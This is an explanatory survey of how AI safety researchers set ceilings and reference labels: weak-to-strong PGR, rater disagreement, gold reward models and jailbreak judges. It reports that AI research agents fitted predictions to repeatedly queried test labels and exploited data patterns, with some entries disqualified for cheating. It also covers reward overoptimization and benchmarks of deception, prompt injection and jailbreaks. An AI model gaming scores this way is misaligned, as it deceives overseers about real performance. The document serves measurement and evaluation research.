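The PGR calculated from these averages is 46% with the usual ceiling and 33% with the higher one.

The higher ceiling is hard to interpret. To reach it, a student would have to pick the right answer whenever the supervisor and the ceiling model disagree. The supervisor also gets some answers right by luck. On yes-or-no questions, a coin flip would be right on half of the ceiling model's mistakes, which would raise the combined ceiling by almost 7 points. The supervisor raised it by only 2.9 points because the two models tend to make the same mistakes. This gain shows that their mistakes differ somewhat, but it doesn't measure how much the supervisor could teach.

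Goel and colleagues also have more direct evidence that supervisors pass on knowledge. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time. They attribute this to the supervisors' teaching, but some of it may be chance, since a second ceiling model with a different seed would probably get some of those questions right too. Students also gained more from weak labels on tasks where their mistakes were less similar to their supervisors'. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, though it weakened to −0.35 after they adjusted for the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor.

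Most of the students' success still came from their own abilities. They correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong. These questions made up about 10% of the total, compared with about 3% that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong.

### Students that beat their ceiling

A student can beat its ceiling by chance, or because its training had some advantage that the ceiling model's training lacked.

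The reward-model study has examples of both. It covers six collections of preference data, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and two model families, Llama and Qwen. Its method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty that keeps the student's activations close to those of the original model, so that training on weak labels doesn't overwrite useful knowledge. On new examples from the same collection as the training data, the ANCHOR student beat its ceiling in 8 of the 12 settings. Its results ranged from 3.16 points below the ceiling to 2.49 points above it.

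These differences average to the 0.11-point lead mentioned earlier. Based on the variation between seeds, the standard error of that average is about 0.14, so there is no clear difference between the students and the ceiling models on average. That is still an impressive result for weak labels. But the study uses the same ceiling for all its methods, apparently from a model trained without the ANCHOR penalty. If the penalty also helps a model trained on correct labels, a fairer ceiling would be higher.

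*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports a student that outperformed the ceiling model, and the supervisor may be the reason. The supervisors in the original experiments were small models fine-tuned for the task, whereas this paper uses ready-made chat models that their developers had already trained extensively. On grade-school maths, the supervisor, a chat version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, scored 74.8%, and the ceiling model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 fine-tuned on correct solutions, scored 80.36%. The best student scored 81.50%, for a PGR of 120.5%. It had learned from the supervisor's step-by-step solutions, after a filter removed those on which the supervisor was inconsistent. Even with a few wrong answers, these solutions may be better training material than the dataset's own.

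### Ceilings on unfamiliar data

A reward model in use will meet requests unlike those in its training data, so there are two possible ceilings. The source ceiling comes from a strong model trained on correct labels for the same dataset as the student. The target ceiling comes from a strong model trained on correct labels for the dataset used in the test. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* uses both to divide a student's gap into two parts, with every model tested on the target dataset:

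target ceiling − student = (target ceiling − source ceiling) + (source ceiling − student)

The first part is the transfer loss, which a strong model would have even if it were trained on correct labels from the source dataset. The second is the weak-supervision loss, the additional loss from training on a weak model's labels instead.

For example, these Llama models took a test from Anthropic's helpfulness data:

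| Model | Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Target ceiling | Correct labels from Anthropic's data | 72.64% |
| ANCHOR student | Weak labels from HelpSteer3 | 61.15% |
| Source ceiling | Correct labels from HelpSteer3 | 60.98% |
| Plain student | Weak labels from HelpSteer3 | 54.42% |
| Weak supervisor | Correct labels from HelpSteer3 | 52.96% |

The plain student is 18.22 points below the target ceiling, of which 11.66 are transfer loss and 6.56 are weak-supervision loss. The ANCHOR student has the same transfer loss, but its weak-supervision loss is −0.17 points. Its PGR is 102% with the source ceiling, so better labels for the HelpSteer3 data would hardly have helped. It falls to 42% with the target ceiling because this student still does much worse than a model trained on the right kind of data.

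Across all the settings, the average gaps in accuracy points were:

| Method | Gap on familiar data | Gap on unfamiliar data | Part due to transfer | Part due to weak supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.01 | 6.37 | 5.22 | 1.15 |
| Confidence technique | 1.56 | 6.27 | 5.22 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 5.22 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | −0.11 | 5.45 | 5.22 | 0.23 |

In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons for and against each reply, and the weak model uses them to choose a label. The transfer loss is the same in every row because it depends only on the two ceilings. With plain training, a team that tested only on familiar data would see a 1-point gap and miss another 5 points that appear on unfamiliar data. Most of those 5 points would remain even if the team replaced its weak labels with correct ones from the same source.

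A model can also score above the target ceiling. On the test for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on that dataset's correct labels scored 89.28%, while a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 3,931 examples from a different dataset, RAIL, scored 93.62%. In all four comparisons with PKU-SafeRLHF as the target, the source ceiling was higher than the target ceiling, which makes the transfer loss negative. Without those four, the average transfer loss is 7.4 points instead of 5.2.

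Some of the transfer loss may not reflect worse judgement. The datasets differ in their prompts and reply styles, and human annotators chose the better reply in HelpSteer3, while GPT-4 chose it in UltraFeedback. A model trained on the target dataset can learn its labellers' habits, including their mistakes, which raises the target ceiling just as the tidy-summary habit did in the earlier example.

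### The automated weak-to-strong study

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported an experiment in which AI agents tried to raise the PGR by inventing new training methods. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The three binary tasks were choosing the better of two chat replies, judging whether a maths solution is correct, and judging whether code is correct. Each task had one test set similar to the training data and another from a different source or with harder problems.

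The two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and they shared code and findings. Their best method reached 0.97, after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 in computing costs. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that when the agents had no assigned directions, they soon settled on similar ideas, and their best PGR was almost three times the human one.

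The comparison shows that agents can make fast progress on a problem with a clear score. It is weaker evidence about whether they are better researchers than people, because the two researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had many more hours.

Anthropic's summary describes a score of 1 as the best performance the strong model could possibly deliver. But a different way of training on the correct labels could raise the ceiling, and the score of 0.97 would then fall.

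Wen and colleagues next tried two of the agents' methods on the maths and coding tasks. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate, but not the methods themselves. The better method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on coding. It relied heavily on the answers the strong model gives before any training, which were much less accurate for code.

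Wen and colleagues also tested a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, uses those estimates to correct the labels, and trains the student on the corrected set. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They think their set-up may be at fault, because they tried only a very simple way of getting the model's own preferences, and these were too faint to correct many labels. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report it is one that had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The production test therefore doesn't show whether the method with a PGR of 0.97 would have worked at that scale.

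### Repeated scoring against the same labels

The agents didn't have the test labels, but they could send predictions to a server and get back a PGR as often as they liked, so they could fit their predictions to the labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was effectively a validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a method. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around 10 over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected cheating, and Wen and colleagues concluded that others should test agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

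A second test set of the same kind may not reveal that a method bypasses the supervisor. On maths and coding, some agents found patterns in the data that predicted the correct labels without help from either model. Methods that used these patterns also did well on test sets from other sources, where the same patterns held. Such a method can have a high PGR even though the student has learned nothing from its supervisor, so the researchers had to read the methods as well as their scores.

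Honest researchers face a milder version of the problem. Suppose 20 methods are equally good, and the measured accuracy of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring method will score 1.9 points too high on average. If the floor and ceiling are 8.2 points apart, this error adds 23 points to its PGR.

Burns and colleagues measured how much the PGR rises when the correct labels are used for just one choice, when to stop training. They picked the point where students' accuracy on those labels was highest, a procedure they call cheating because real supervisors wouldn't have the labels. This raised the PGR by about 5 points on the preference task and 15 points on the language benchmarks, compared with the end of training. They also checked their methods against the correct labels many times during development. To limit the effect of these checks,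 they held out their largest model and about half of the language benchmarks until the methods were ready.

The maths experiments in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* show what happens to selected results on a larger test. The paper tried 20 filter settings for one pair of models on 500 problems, then tested 13 of the resulting students on the full set of 5,000. These are three of them:

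| | Accuracy on 500 | PGR on 500 | Accuracy on 5,000 | PGR on 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 11.4% | 0% | 9.34% | 0% |
| Ceiling | 19.6% | 100% | 20.12% | 100% |
| Student A | 21.2% | 119.5% | 19.96% | 98.5% |
| Student B | 21.4% | 122.0% | 21.3% | 111.0% |
| Student C | 21.8% | 126.8% | 20.9% | 107.2% |

Student B's accuracy is almost the same on both sets, but its PGR is 11 points lower on the full set. Nearly all of that drop comes from the gap between the floor and the ceiling, which is 8.2 points on the small set and 10.8 on the full one.

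Seven of the 13 students beat the ceiling on the small set of 500 problems, but only three did on the full set of 5,000. Student A fell from well above the ceiling to just below it. Student C had the highest score of all 20 settings on the small set, but Student B scored higher than C on the full set.

The paper concludes that the 500 problems are a reliable substitute for the full set. This is reasonable for accuracy, which differs between the two sets by no more than about 2 points for any student. It's less convincing for the claim that students surpass their ceiling. Even on 5,000 problems, student B's lead of 1.2 points has a standard error of about 0.8 if the two scores vary independently, and B is the best of 13 students.

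## A perfect score as the ceiling when people disagree about the labels

A ceiling model takes time to train, and its score changes from one training run to the next. In their August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues avoided both problems by fixing the ceiling at 1 when their AI agents trained misbehaviour out of small open models. For each benchmark, they calculated

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

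where the baseline is the model's score before the extra training. The result for each kind of misbehaviour is the geometric mean of three to five benchmarks (the *n*th root of the product of *n* fractions). Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary average, so two strong results can't make up for a weak one.

| Misbehaviour | Model | Headroom closed by the best method |
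|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

Each figure is the highest score among 44 to 221 methods, so luck has probably raised it a little. The same model, Qwen3.5-2B, is at both ends of the table, so differences between models can't be the whole explanation. The agents may have found sycophancy harder to fix, or the highest achievable score for sycophancy may be further below 1.

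### What a score of 1 means

Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" determines whether a method works. On tasks that are hard to supervise, people may miss an AI agent's mistakes. A benchmark at least applies the same test to every method, however persuasively the agent describes its work.

Someone had to choose the benchmark's labels or write its grading instructions. Before using a benchmark, the team inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses, partly to check that the labels were accurate. If 11% of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. Inspection also doesn't settle labels that informed people disagree about, because the inspector's approval is one more opinion.

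The meaning of a perfect score also depends on the scorer. A rule-based scorer compares the model's answer, or the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, with a fixed key, so a score of 1 means complete agreement with the key. A judge-based scorer uses a language model to grade free-form replies, so a 1 means the judge found nothing to mark down. Judges also make mistakes, which the next section covers. A trajectory-based scorer grades a whole conversation or series of actions, and one doubtful step can keep an otherwise clean transcript from a perfect score.

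For some kinds of misbehaviour, people would mostly agree on the right answer. The deception benchmarks compare what a model states under pressure with what it states without pressure, so a perfect score means it never contradicts its own stated beliefs. In a prompt injection test, the model either follows the instruction hidden in a document or it doesn't.

Other cases are matters of judgement. One of the three sycophancy benchmarks uses posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers, who often disagree, vote on who was in the wrong. The study defines power seeking as covert or harmful action for a "gratuitous" advantage, and people can also disagree about what is gratuitous.

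Even a thoroughly trained model may score well below a perfect score. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced new training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit. The released Claude Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. If the ceiling were the released model's score instead of a perfect score, the 65% would become about 90%. The released model may have fallen short of 100% because it still misbehaves, or because the auditor's judge marks down behaviour that some people would accept.

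### The reachable score

If 70% of qualified raters call a reply harmful, no single answer can match more than 70% of them. The best a monitor can do is to give the most common answer every time. Its reachable score, when the reference label comes from one randomly chosen rater, is therefore

reachable score = average over all items of the largest share of raters who give the same answer

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) expresses the same quantity as an error rate. The lowest error any model can have is 1 minus the reachable score.

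Here is how it works for five replies:

| Reply | Raters who call it harmful | Best answer | Raters who match the best answer | Monitor's answer | Raters who match the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | Harmful | 100% | Harmful | 100% |
| B | 90% | Harmful | 90% | Harmful | 90% |
| C | 70% | Harmful | 70% | Harmful | 70% |
| D | 40% | Safe | 60% | Harmful | 40% |
| E | 20% | Safe | 80% | Safe | 80% |
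| Average | 64% | | 80% | | 76% |

The floor is 64%, the score of a monitor that labels everything harmful. The monitor in the table scores 76%, which closes (76 − 64)/(100 − 64), or 33%, of the gap between the floor and a ceiling of 100%. If the ceiling is instead 80%, the highest reachable score, the monitor closes 12/16, or 75%, of the gap.

Evaluators more often use the majority answer as the label. If they know the true majority for every reply, a perfect score is possible again. The floor then gets three of the five replies right and the monitor gets four, so the monitor closes 50% of the headroom. Its one mistake, on reply D, counts against it much more than before, because the majority label leaves out the 40% of raters who agreed with the monitor.

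When only a few raters label each reply, the majority label depends partly on which raters were chosen. Three of five raters might call reply D harmful even though most people wouldn't. If five randomly chosen raters label each reply, a monitor that always gives the answer most people would give will score 89% on average.

Contested labels could also lower the results in the August 2026 study. Suppose one of the three sycophancy benchmarks has a baseline of 0.5, and disagreement about its labels limits the best possible score to 0.8. A perfect method would close 60% of the headroom there. If it closed 100% on the other two, its geometric mean would be the cube root of 0.6, or 84%. As a share of that maximum, the reported 26% would become 31%. This much disagreement would explain only a small part of the difference between the sycophancy and reward hacking results.

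Comparisons between methods for the same misbehaviour are safer, because changing a benchmark's ceiling multiplies every method's geometric mean by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. The agents' best methods beat human researchers' best ideas on all seven kinds of misbehaviour for which there were human ideas, and this result doesn't depend on the ceiling.

### Scores at different levels of agreement

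Elangovan and colleagues used 500 chest X-rays to measure the effect of disagreement. Five radiologists independently marked each image for nine findings, such as an enlarged heart, and the majority answer became the reference label. Three other radiologists and four AI models then labeled the same images for the same findings.

The team predicted that another radiologist would match the majority about as often as the original five did. That would be 60% of the time when the five split 3–2, and nearly always when they were unanimous. On average, the three radiologists matched 63% of the 3–2 labels and 95% of the unanimous ones.

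The gap between the radiologists and the models was largest where the labels were most certain. These are the accuracies for spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers:

| Reference radiologists who agree | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 5 |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 13 |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 26 |
| All images | 500 | 93% | 72% | 21 |

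A test set of mostly disputed images would make Gemini 3 look almost as good as the radiologists. Disagreement also changed which model looked better. Gemini 3 was ahead of the older Gemini 2.5 on unanimous labels but appeared worse on labels with a 3–2 split.

The results for enlarged hearts are weaker evidence, though the change in F1 score (which combines precision and recall) looks just as striking. Across all 500 images, Gemini 3 scored 0.66 and the radiologists averaged 0.68. On the 162 unanimous images, the scores were 0.35 and 0.70. Only about six of those images showed an enlarged heart, so a few mistakes could change the F1 score a lot. Accuracy differed much less, at 91% and 98%.

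Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement (stratifying them) whenever experts themselves don't score highly. They also recommend giving the number of items, number of raters and share of positive cases for each level. For yes-or-no tasks, they wouldn't draw conclusions from an overall score below 80% without this breakdown.

Stratifying by rater agreement has limits. Five raters give only a rough measure of agreement. If 80% of radiologists would see a finding in an image, five chosen at random will all agree about a third of the time. Unanimous items also tend to be easy, so a monitor that does well on them could still fail on ambiguous transcripts, which may include the misbehaviour that is hardest to recognise.

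### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

A model can score higher than the rate at which human judges agree, which Gale, Church and Yarowsky used as the ceiling for their word-sense programs. If a share *p* of raters call a reply harmful, two randomly chosen raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A model that always gives the majority answer matches a random rater with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger, and this is never lower than the probability that two raters agree.

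In the five-reply example, two random raters agree 72% of the time. The monitor agrees with a random rater 76% of the time, even though it gets reply D wrong. It can beat the human rate because a person sometimes holds the minority view, which a monitor that has learned to predict the majority avoids.

Russell Richie and two colleagues used simulations in 2022 to argue that agreement between annotators isn't a ceiling on machine learning performance. In one of their cases, models had an F1 score of 67% and humans had 57%. Elangovan and colleagues reply that such a lead could easily be due to chance. If experts agree with the majority 60% of the time, an expert who labels 100 items has a 97% chance of scoring between 50% and 70%, and almost no chance of scoring above 80%.

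This could explain a lead on a small test, but the calculation assumes that the model answers as a randomly chosen expert would. A model that predicts the majority answer doesn't do that, and its lead would remain on a larger test.

A model can also beat individual raters by being right when they are wrong. Suppose the question is whether a reply revealed a password, and each rater independently answers correctly 80% of the time. Two raters agree 68% of the time, while a monitor that is always right matches a random rater 80% of the time. This limits the monitor's measured score to 80%, although its true accuracy is 100%.

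A monitor that only learned to predict the majority would also score 80%, so an evaluator can't tell from the ratings which of the two monitors they have. If the raters share a mistake, the monitor that predicts their ratings will score higher than the one that is right. To tell the monitors apart, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as a search for the password in the reply. For a question like whether a joke is offensive, there may be no such evidence.

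### Separate raters for the ceiling and the test

To calculate the reachable score of 80% in the example, evaluators would need to know what all qualified raters would answer. They usually have only a few ratings per item, and small groups look more unanimous than the population. If 80% of people would call a reply safe, three raters will all give the same answer 52% of the time. Estimating each share from three raters would give an average reachable score of 86% for the five replies, which is 6 points too high.

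Part of the problem is that the same ratings determine both the best answer and its score. Inoshita therefore splits each item's raters into two groups. Group A's most common answer is used as the ceiling, and group B scores both that answer and the method. This way, the chance preferences of the raters who chose the answer don't inflate the ceiling.

With three raters in group A, the ceiling for the five replies would be 75% on average. This is 5 points too low, because three raters sometimes choose the minority answer. The monitor, at 76%, would be above its ceiling, and the gap would be −1 point.

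Inoshita treats a negative gap, where a method scores above the ceiling, as a warning sign if it's larger than the sampling error. The ceiling may be too low, the method may have seen the test labels, or the evaluators may have scored the method and the ceiling differently. A negative gap isn't evidence of superhuman judgement, because nothing can beat the true reachable score except by luck.

The method used to estimate the lowest possible error rate can determine whether a classifier seems to have room for improvement. Inoshita studied a classifier that sorts online comments by emotion, using a dataset with an average of 3.4 raters per comment. With seven emotion categories, the classifier was wrong 38.8% of the time. The estimated minimum error for any model was 25.8% based on the raw shares, but 39.1% after a standard correction for small samples. Adjusting the raw figure for careless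 labelling lowered it to 19.7%.

Estimates of the share of the classifier's errors that were unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, though a share above 100% is impossible. Inoshita concludes only that at least about 33% were unavoidable. For a classifier of offensive language, tested on data with five raters per item, the most cautious estimate was 41%.

### Safety data with individual ratings

Most safety datasets have too few ratings per item for these methods, but DICES is an exception. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part, 123 people in the United States rated all 350 conversations on 16 safety questions. The team removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. A second part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from people in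 India and the United States.

A rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of the safety questions. In the first part, just over 60% of ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

Trust and safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts labelled 30% of the conversations unsafe that the crowd had labelled safe, and 4% safe that the crowd had labelled unsafe. A monitor that predicted the crowd's majority perfectly would therefore score 66% against the experts. Whether that counts as failure depends on whose judgement the monitor is supposed to follow. The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may be applying company policy more strictly than the public would.

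Disagreement within the crowd also matters. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) fitted a probability distribution to the DICES ratings for use in simulations. The fitted values imply that a monitor that always answers "safe" would match a random rater 59% of the time, and that the best possible monitor would reach only about 62%. If the ceiling were set at 100%, even the best possible monitor would appear to close just 8% of the headroom. The exact figures depend on how well the distribution fits. Using the majority of all 104 raters as the label would bring the ceiling back close to 100%.

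### How many raters are enough

Datasets typically have three to five raters per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary of Google's research, concludes that evaluators often need more than ten. It also finds that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if evaluators divide them sensibly between items and raters.

The best division depends on the metric. In the *Forest vs Tree* simulations, one model answers exactly as the human raters do, and a second model's answers include some random noise. The question is how many ratings it takes to show that the first is better. With 30% noise, the results for DICES were:

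| Metric | Ratings needed | Raters per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority answer | 1,000 | 1 |
| Distance between the model's and the raters' shares of each answer | 500 | 80 |

For accuracy, rating more conversations helps more than adding raters, which makes little difference. Comparing the full range of opinion takes many raters but only about six conversations. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also reports, based on seven datasets, that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible for the same total budget.

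Six conversations would be a poor safety test, though. The simulated noise affects every conversation in the same way, whereas a real model may fail only on certain topics, and a small set could include none of those topics.

These simulations also treat every rating as independent, but one strict rater can affect the labels of hundreds of conversations. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) resampled real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. For DICES, accuracy then required 5,000 ratings at 40 per conversation, and the distance between shares required 1,000 ratings at 100 per conversation.

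Much of the increase for accuracy came from other differences between the two simulations, since the resampled data needed 5,000 ratings even without tracking raters. Tracking had a clearer effect on social media comments that people had labelled in batches of 20. Separating the models by accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored the batches and 2,500 when it included them. On DICES, with raters tracked and 20% noise instead of 30%, even 50,000 ratings weren't enough to separate the two models by accuracy.

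These budgets are for telling two models apart. Estimating the ceiling from the share of raters who chose each label takes several ratings per item, whatever the metric, because with one rater every item looks unanimous and the estimate is always 100%. For the five replies in the earlier example, the average estimate falls from 86% with three raters to 81% with ten, close to the true value of 80%.

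## Another model or a program used as the source of truth

Comparing two models can take thousands of human ratings, and tracking a model through training would take new ratings at every step. Many researchers therefore use a stand-in oracle, usually a language model or a program that runs code. It can label every output, so they can calculate how far a method falls short of the best possible score on as many outputs as they like. But the result is exact only relative to the stand-in's labels, so a method that reproduces the stand-in's mistakes is scored as correct.

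### Gold reward models

Developers often train chatbots to get high scores from a reward model. Since a reward model is an imperfect guide to what people want, replies can get worse while their scores keep rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set out to measure this effect. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people:

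1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters scored 100,000 pairs of replies, and the higher-scoring reply in each pair became the preferred one.
2. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels.
3. The researchers optimised a chatbot for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score as they went.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes *n* replies and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training makes replies with high proxy scores more likely. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot's replies have moved from those of the original model, the gold score follows

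best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy and its training data. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is a score of 1, reached by choosing the best of about 150 replies. Choosing the best of 60,000 gives only 0.66.

The stand-in made it practical to test such a formula properly. Gao and his colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, then checked that it held for up to 60,000. They also found that larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, though proxies learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

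This design measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model's labels. It can't measure how far those labels depart from what people want, which Gao and colleagues call its main limitation. Suppose people would give a long-winded reply 2 points, the gold model overrates length and gives it 5, and a proxy trained on the gold labels gives it 6. The measured gap is 1 point, but the proxy's score is 4 points too high. The gold score could also keep rising after people had begun to prefer the earlier replies.

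*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a proxy to capture. The size difference guarantees that the proxies make some mistakes the gold model doesn't, but it doesn't remove the mistakes they share. In the original experiment, the gold model and the proxies all started from GPT-3 models.

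Earlier evidence from human labels shows a similar rise and fall. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people at first preferred the summaries of a model optimised against a reward model. With more optimisation their preference declined, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's choices. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that nearly all previous studies used synthetic set-ups, in which a model replaces human labellers, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to provide scores during training. Its own, more realistic test used GPT-4o to imitate people. Human data therefore support the general shape of the curve, but the fitted values of α and β describe the gold model.

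### The same answers under two oracles

A study from outside AI safety compared two stand-in oracles with human experts on the same answers from text-to-SQL systems, which turn questions into SQL database queries. Each benchmark question comes with a reference query, and a program marks a system's query as correct if both queries return the same table.

The usual oracle runs the queries on the single database that comes with the benchmark. This is lenient because queries with different meanings can return the same table by coincidence. A stricter oracle, called a test suite, also requires matching results on another 24 to 59 databases.

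In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) applied both oracles to systems that decline to answer when they are unsure. For each question, a model writes 50 queries, and a program groups the ones that return the same results. The share in the largest group is the system's confidence. The researchers used the single-database labels for half of the questions to set a confidence threshold meant to keep wrong answers to at most 10% of all questions. They then measured that percentage on the other half.

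For two of the models, two SQL experts also judged all 1,028 distinct answers from one run, without seeing either oracle's labels. The measured risk depended heavily on who did the marking:

| Source of the labels | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Single database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Test suite | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The single database made both systems look safer than the experts judged them to be. The test suite erred in opposite directions for XiYan-32B and Kwai-32B, so the stricter oracle doesn't give an upper limit on the risk.

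The test suite wasn't more accurate overall, either. When the two experts agreed on an answer, the test suite matched their judgment 77% and 74% of the time, and the single database did so 79% and 80% of the time. The experts found fault with only 37% and 36% of the answers the test suite rejected, and with 18% and 15% of those it accepted.

Both oracles use the same reference queries, so they share any errors in them. One question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for the name in lower case, but the database stores it with capitals, so the query finds nothing. A model that returns the right number fails under both oracles. From a separate expert audit, Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions have a defective reference query. (The experts in that audit worked in the same laboratory as the study's authors and had seen examples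 of suspected defects.)

### Scores built from the oracle that grades them

The confidence score also depends on an oracle, because a program has to run the 50 queries to group them. Liu and colleagues therefore built the score twice, once with each oracle. They compared how well the two versions separated right answers from wrong ones, using the area under the ROC curve. These are the leads of the test-suite version, in points, with 95% intervals for the expert labels:

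| Source of the labels | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Experts | 1.5 (−1.2 to 4.3) | 7.0 (2.2 to 11.7) |

The leads for Kwai-32B and XiYan-32B look equally convincing under the test suite's own labels. The experts' labels confirm only the lead for Kwai-32B. For XiYan-32B, the interval under those labels includes zero and excludes the original 8.3 points.

The same dependence appeared in all 16 combinations of the study's four grouping-based scores and four models. Each score did better when evaluated against labels from the oracle used to build it. Two scores based only on the model's own probabilities did not show this pattern.

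A score could do better under its own oracle because that oracle's groups contain useful information, or because the score and the labels share the same mistakes. The researchers tried to guess which before they had any expert labels. They chose Kwai-32B because its results looked circular and XiYan-32B because its results didn't, but the experts' labels indicated the opposite. This covers only two models on one benchmark, but it's a good reason not to rely on the oracle's own results to decide between the two explanations. A safety team has the same problem if it trains a monitor on a judge's labels and then tests the monitor with that judge.

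### How often judges are wrong

In AI safety, the stand-in oracle is usually a judge. Much of the evidence on judges' errors comes from jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge classifies the attack as successful.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluation methods with human labels. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. On a set of 400 replies that included refusals, it had an accuracy of 92.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks as successful. On a second set of 330 replies without refusals, the figures were 95.2% and 3.9%. The developers of JADES created the first set, which might have favoured their method, but JADES also came first on the second set,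 which another team created.

Accuracy is again misleading when most attacks fail. On the second set, where 73 of the 330 attacks had succeeded, the JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the attacks it flagged as successful had in fact succeeded.

A judge can also have a plausible success rate while flagging the wrong replies. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight judges on 1,040 replies to one attack. A human reader counted 48 successes, or 4.6%. These are the results for four of the judges:

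| Judge | Successes missed, of 48 | Failures flagged, of 992 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI's moderation filter came closest to the human rate, even though it missed 35 of the 48 successes, because its false alarms offset the misses. Many of the false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The filter received only the reply, without the request.

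Some of the "errors" in the table are differences of opinion. The human labels came from one person, who required fake news to be plausible enough to cause harm. One model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody.

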